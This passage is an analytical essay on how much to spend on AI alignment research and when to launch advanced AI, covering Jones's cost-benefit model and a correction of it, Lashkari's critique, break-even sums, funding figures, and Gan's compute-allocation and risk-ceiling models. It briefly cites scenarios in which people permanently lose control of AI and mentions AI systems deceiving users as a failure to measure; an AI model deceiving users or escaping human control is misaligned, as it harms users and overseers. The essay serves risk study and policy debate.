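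A speed limit fits Bostrom's expectation that much of the useful safety work needs a working system, because it allows some progress while leaving time to learn. An outright halt would stop that learning. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has one company and one regulator, so it doesn't cover rivals in countries without a limit. They also give no figure for how fast AI should advance, and they leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They think that calls in 2023 for a pause on giant AI experiments look premature in hindsight.

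## The case for spending on alignment research

The best time to launch advanced AI depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, and more funding might speed that research up. Much of the money would go to alignment research, work meant to ensure that AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a very large upside, extra funding doubled k, the rate at which research lowers the risk, from 0.1 to 0.2. The best wait would fall from 9 years to 7.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 percent to 11 percent. A person alive today would have a 74 percent chance of receiving the benefits, up from 64 percent. Nobody has measured how much money it would take to double k.

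### Jones's model

Jones treats AI like a disease that might kill everybody once. People divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then AI either kills them all or never threatens them again. They should spend more on safety as long as another dollar adds more to their expected future than it would have added to their consumption. The model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI in any case, and it covers every kind of spending that lowers the risk. After spending, the risk is

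p₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n],

where p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and n is total spending measured in years of GDP. The last number, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove. Jones sets p₀ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half. A whole year of US output would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and no amount of money could lower it below 0.5 percent.

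The model's recommended spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years if each life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight. The table shows how this figure varies as each assumption is changed separately.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
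| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Lives valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Very effective research justifies less spending than the baseline, because it takes less money to eliminate the risk that research can remove. The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population. Jones values each of those future lives at twice the value of the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40.

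Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. With one future generation included, it was at least 1 percent of GDP in 84 percent of the runs. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure the probability that spending 1 percent of GDP would be worthwhile.

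### The assumed effectiveness of spending

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations seem to count the safety gained from all ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one of them.

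If the comparison includes all ten years of lost consumption, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending would be worthwhile only if a year of GDP removed more than about 80 percent of the removable risk. With one future generation included, the same correction lowers the best level of spending from 29.5 percent of GDP a year to about 5 percent. It would also reduce the number of random runs that favour spending 1 percent.

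Jones's simpler argument, that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, doesn't have this problem. But $100,000 is the most people should pay to eliminate the risk, and the argument doesn't show whether spending would reduce it at all.

In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but puts two question marks beside one of its numbers. Jones's rough calculation assumes that spending 1 percent more on safety would lower the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, which justifies spending about $1,000 per person. In the full model's baseline, the reduction is 0.275 percent, and the recommended spending is about $14,000 per person a year. No data support either the 0.01 percent or the 0.275 percent figure.

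Lashkari also questions whether safety spending is separate from the decision about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a 0.3 percent risk of death. Lashkari replies that the deaths from Covid and the costs of preventing them were much easier to identify than they are for AI. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and the US spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it.

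Lashkari also objects that surveys of AI researchers may exaggerate the danger because of the wording of their questions and the way people judge small probabilities. Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent is already well below the 5 percent median in the largest survey, so it allows for a good deal of exaggeration. But if the true risk were 0.1 percent, optimal spending would be zero even in the uncorrected model.

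### What a small cut in the risk is worth

A break-even sum avoids most of the model's assumptions. If research lowers p by 0.1 percentage points for 335 million Americans, each with a life valued at $10 million, it is worth

0.001 × 335,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.35 trillion.

This estimate counts only the lives that people already have and excludes the benefits of AI. The table compares it with the cost of a $10 billion research programme and shows how the comparison changes if the research is less effective.

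| Effectiveness of $10 billion | Cut in p, percentage points | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.1 | $3.35 trillion | $335 |
| 100 times less | 0.001 | $33.5 billion | $3.35 |
| As in Jones's baseline | 0.00012 | $4 billion | $0.41 |
| 1,000 times less | 0.0001 | $3.35 billion | $0.34 |

The programme breaks even if it cuts p by 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in 335,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the reduction is smaller than that. In his formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth billion. Researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, so a small field could get far more from its first few billion dollars than the formula implies. It could also get nothing, if the problem is too hard or if methods that work on today's systems fail on stronger ones.

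A programme can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of matching the result in the first row and otherwise achieves nothing. Its average value is $335 billion, although its median is zero. As with other lopsided estimates, the average is reliable only if the 10 percent guess is reasonable.

### How much people spend now

Philanthropists gave about $0.55 billion to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the figures for individual funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin*. More than half of the 2026 total is an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another, and some will go to work other than alignment research, such as biosecurity. They exclude spending by governments and AI companies.

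Philanthropic spending of $1.8 billion is about 0.006 percent of US GDP, and 1 percent of GDP would be roughly 160 times as much. By the break-even calculation, a year of spending at the $1.8 billion level pays for itself if it lowers p by one chance in about 1.9 million.

Funding for AI safety may soon grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Safety funding on that scale would rise and fall with the value of the companies whose products it is meant to make safe.

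Companies' own spending is harder to compare because they report it as a share of computing power, if at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how AI companies allocate their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. Data from one week at one company can't establish a trend, and the share doesn't measure how much safer the models became.

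### What ordinary government rules imply

Shulman and Thornley apply the rules US agencies already use for roads and pollution. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest official rate, gives

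$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion,

which still exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and the standard official values, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The result is only weak support for alignment research in particular, since about $300 billion of the package would go on protection against pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. Under the strictest of these assumptions, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The estimated effect is also a judgement, as it is in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit what people now know and saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

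They add that countries could share the cost. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail this test for the US alone but could pass it for a group of countries, because people everywhere would be safer. AI companies may spend too little for the same reason, since a company pays the whole cost of its safety research while nearly all of the people it protects are outsiders. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would fund safety research.

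### Why a larger upside raises both spending and acceptable risk

Suppose that people have W years of life left without advanced AI, and that AI would add V more if it causes no catastrophe. Launching it gives them (1 − p) × (W + V) years on average. Research that cuts p by Δ therefore adds

Δ × (W + V) years,

and, if the quality of life stays the same, Bostrom's rule for launching becomes

p < V / (W + V).

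Both expressions rise with V, as the table shows for people with 40 years left.

| Years that AI would add | Largest acceptable risk | Value of cutting p by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 years |
| 20 | 33% | 0.6 years |
| 60 | 60% | 1 year |
| 1,360 | 97% | 14 years |

The larger the potential benefits of advanced AI, the more risk people should accept to launch it and the more they should pay to reduce that risk. Larger benefits make a dangerous launch more attractive compared with no launch, but they also increase the value of making the launch safer. Someone with a fatal illness might agree to an operation that half of patients survive. The more years the operation offers, the more that person should pay for a surgeon whose patients survive 60 percent of the time.

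The upside raises the break-even sum in the same proportion. If AI would add 20 years to the 40 that people have left, a cut of 0.1 points is worth $5 trillion instead of $3.35 trillion. If it would add 1,360 years, the cut is worth $117 trillion without discounting, which is about four years of US output and far more than Americans could pay. At a 3 percent discount rate, that value falls to about $6 trillion, so even the most extreme forecast of longer life does not quite double the value of safety research.

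### Paying with money and paying with delay

A larger upside strengthens the case for alignment research that requires only money, because the benefit of the research grows while its price stays the same. When research also requires delaying AI, a larger upside increases the loss from waiting too. As the upside grows, people should therefore spend more on safety but delay for about the same length of time.

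AI companies face a version of this choice when they decide where to find computing power for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research (making its models stronger), 45 percent for serving customers, and 5 percent for safety. Shifting more computing power to safety from customers reduces the services the company can sell, and so its revenue, but doesn't delay stronger models, while shifting it from capability research delays all of them.

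Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 percent. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during those 18 months, about two months' worth, and the company does more of the extra safety work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. A starting risk of 25 percent would fall to 14 percent. Doing the work early is better because it protects everything that comes later.

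Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research would delay the end of the period by only about three days. It would also reduce risk about 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge would have more time to build up before each new model. Whether it would also sacrifice less benefit depends on how much computing power customers get once the race is over. If they could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs, delay would lose a lot of benefit, and the company should take the computing power from customers instead. If they would end up with less than about 64 percent of the company's computing power, the company should slow its capability research as well.

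Gan counts lost services as the only harm from delay. If finished AI would cure diseases, delay would also mean more deaths from those diseases, and those deaths would strengthen the case for taking computing power from customers.

### When nobody knows how productive the research is

A regulator may want to promise to limit both danger and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario to show that keeping both promises depends on how productive safety research is. The risk ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

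1. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times.
2. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan infers from the forecasters' judgements. The whole job would take about 17 months.
3. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less than 17/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan infers, no policy can keep both promises.

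Under one policy that works, the company spends the first year on safety alone. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then develop its models at the original speed with one-eighth of its computers instead of half. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan infers, and the risk of catastrophe is then at most 8 percent. But customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

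Better evidence would reduce the loss to customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the inferred level, seven and a half months of safety work at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research can make things worse. Under that assumption, one rule in Gan's comparison, which cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because people would live with each dangerous model for longer.

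These figures follow from one group's assumptions, which Gan describes as judgements, not estimates. The inferred productivity of research rests on a guess that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The results also depend on the assumption that what researchers learn from one model still protects against much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, the policy of a year's safety work would need research to be more productive than Gan infers.

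### Does the case hold whatever the upside?

Someone could argue for caution without knowing V. If V is small, people give up little by not building advanced AI. If V is large, each reduction in risk is worth more because there is more to lose.

The argument supports reducing risk in general more strongly than it supports alignment research in particular. When V is small, the cheapest protection is not to build the AI, and that requires no alignment research. Research is still valuable if someone else will build it anyway, because a catastrophe would take away the years of life that people already have. The $3.35 trillion in the break-even sum includes only those years, so it applies whether V is large or small.

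There are several cases in which the argument for research fails.

- The risk may be negligible. If p were one in a million, removing it completely would be worth $3.35 billion to Americans, less than two years of philanthropic spending at the 2026 rate.
- The research may not work, or companies may have been about to do it themselves, so that a grant for it changes nothing.
- The research may mainly speed up deployment. Suppose that p is 20 percent and falls by about 2 points a year. A discovery that lowers it by one point but leads companies to launch a year earlier leaves people in more danger than before. Many alignment methods also make models more useful, so this could easily happen.
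- The money may do more good elsewhere. Some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, so $10 billion would save 2 million people if those charities could use that much. To save as many of the 8.2 billion people alive, alignment research at the same cost would have to lower p by 0.024 points, about 80 times the break-even level for Americans alone.

The last comparison is much harder to pass than the official test, because governments value an American life at about 2,000 times what those charities spend to save one. The comparison changes if it includes future generations, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

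### Learning before an irreversible step

Nobody can undo a launch that ends in catastrophe, so it is valuable to learn more about the risk before launching. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe, p, is equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent, that people have 40 years left to live without AI, and that a successful launch would add 20. At the average risk of 40 percent, launching gives an expected 0.6 × 60 = 36 years, which is less than 40, so without more information people should not launch.

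If they could first find out which risk is real, they would launch at 10 percent, which gives 54 years, and keep their 40 years if the risk is 70 percent. The average is

(54 + 40) / 2 = 47 years.

The information is therefore worth seven years of life per person. With a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, each year of waiting for it reduces life per person by about 0.2 years on average, so it would be worth waiting many years for.

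Information has this kind of value only when it could change a decision. If the risk were either 5 or 15 percent, people would launch in both cases, so learning which was right would not change that decision. It could still affect how much they spent on safety before launching.

A better estimate of V helps people decide whether to build advanced AI at all and how much money to spend on its safety. It helps much less in choosing a launch date, because the best date hardly depends on V once V is large. Medical trials of AI-designed drugs would therefore help with the first two decisions, but choosing a launch date depends more on evidence about alignment research.

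Lashkari notes that Jones's model leaves out learning, because people in it choose their spending only once. In practice, a government could fund research for a few years and then increase or cut the budget according to what the research achieved. Researchers could inform that decision by recording in advance how much they expect a method to reduce a particular failure, such as deceiving users, and then applying the method unchanged to the next, stronger model. If its effect disappeared, the regulator in Gan's scenario would have to plan for low productivity, and more money for the same kind of research would buy little safety.
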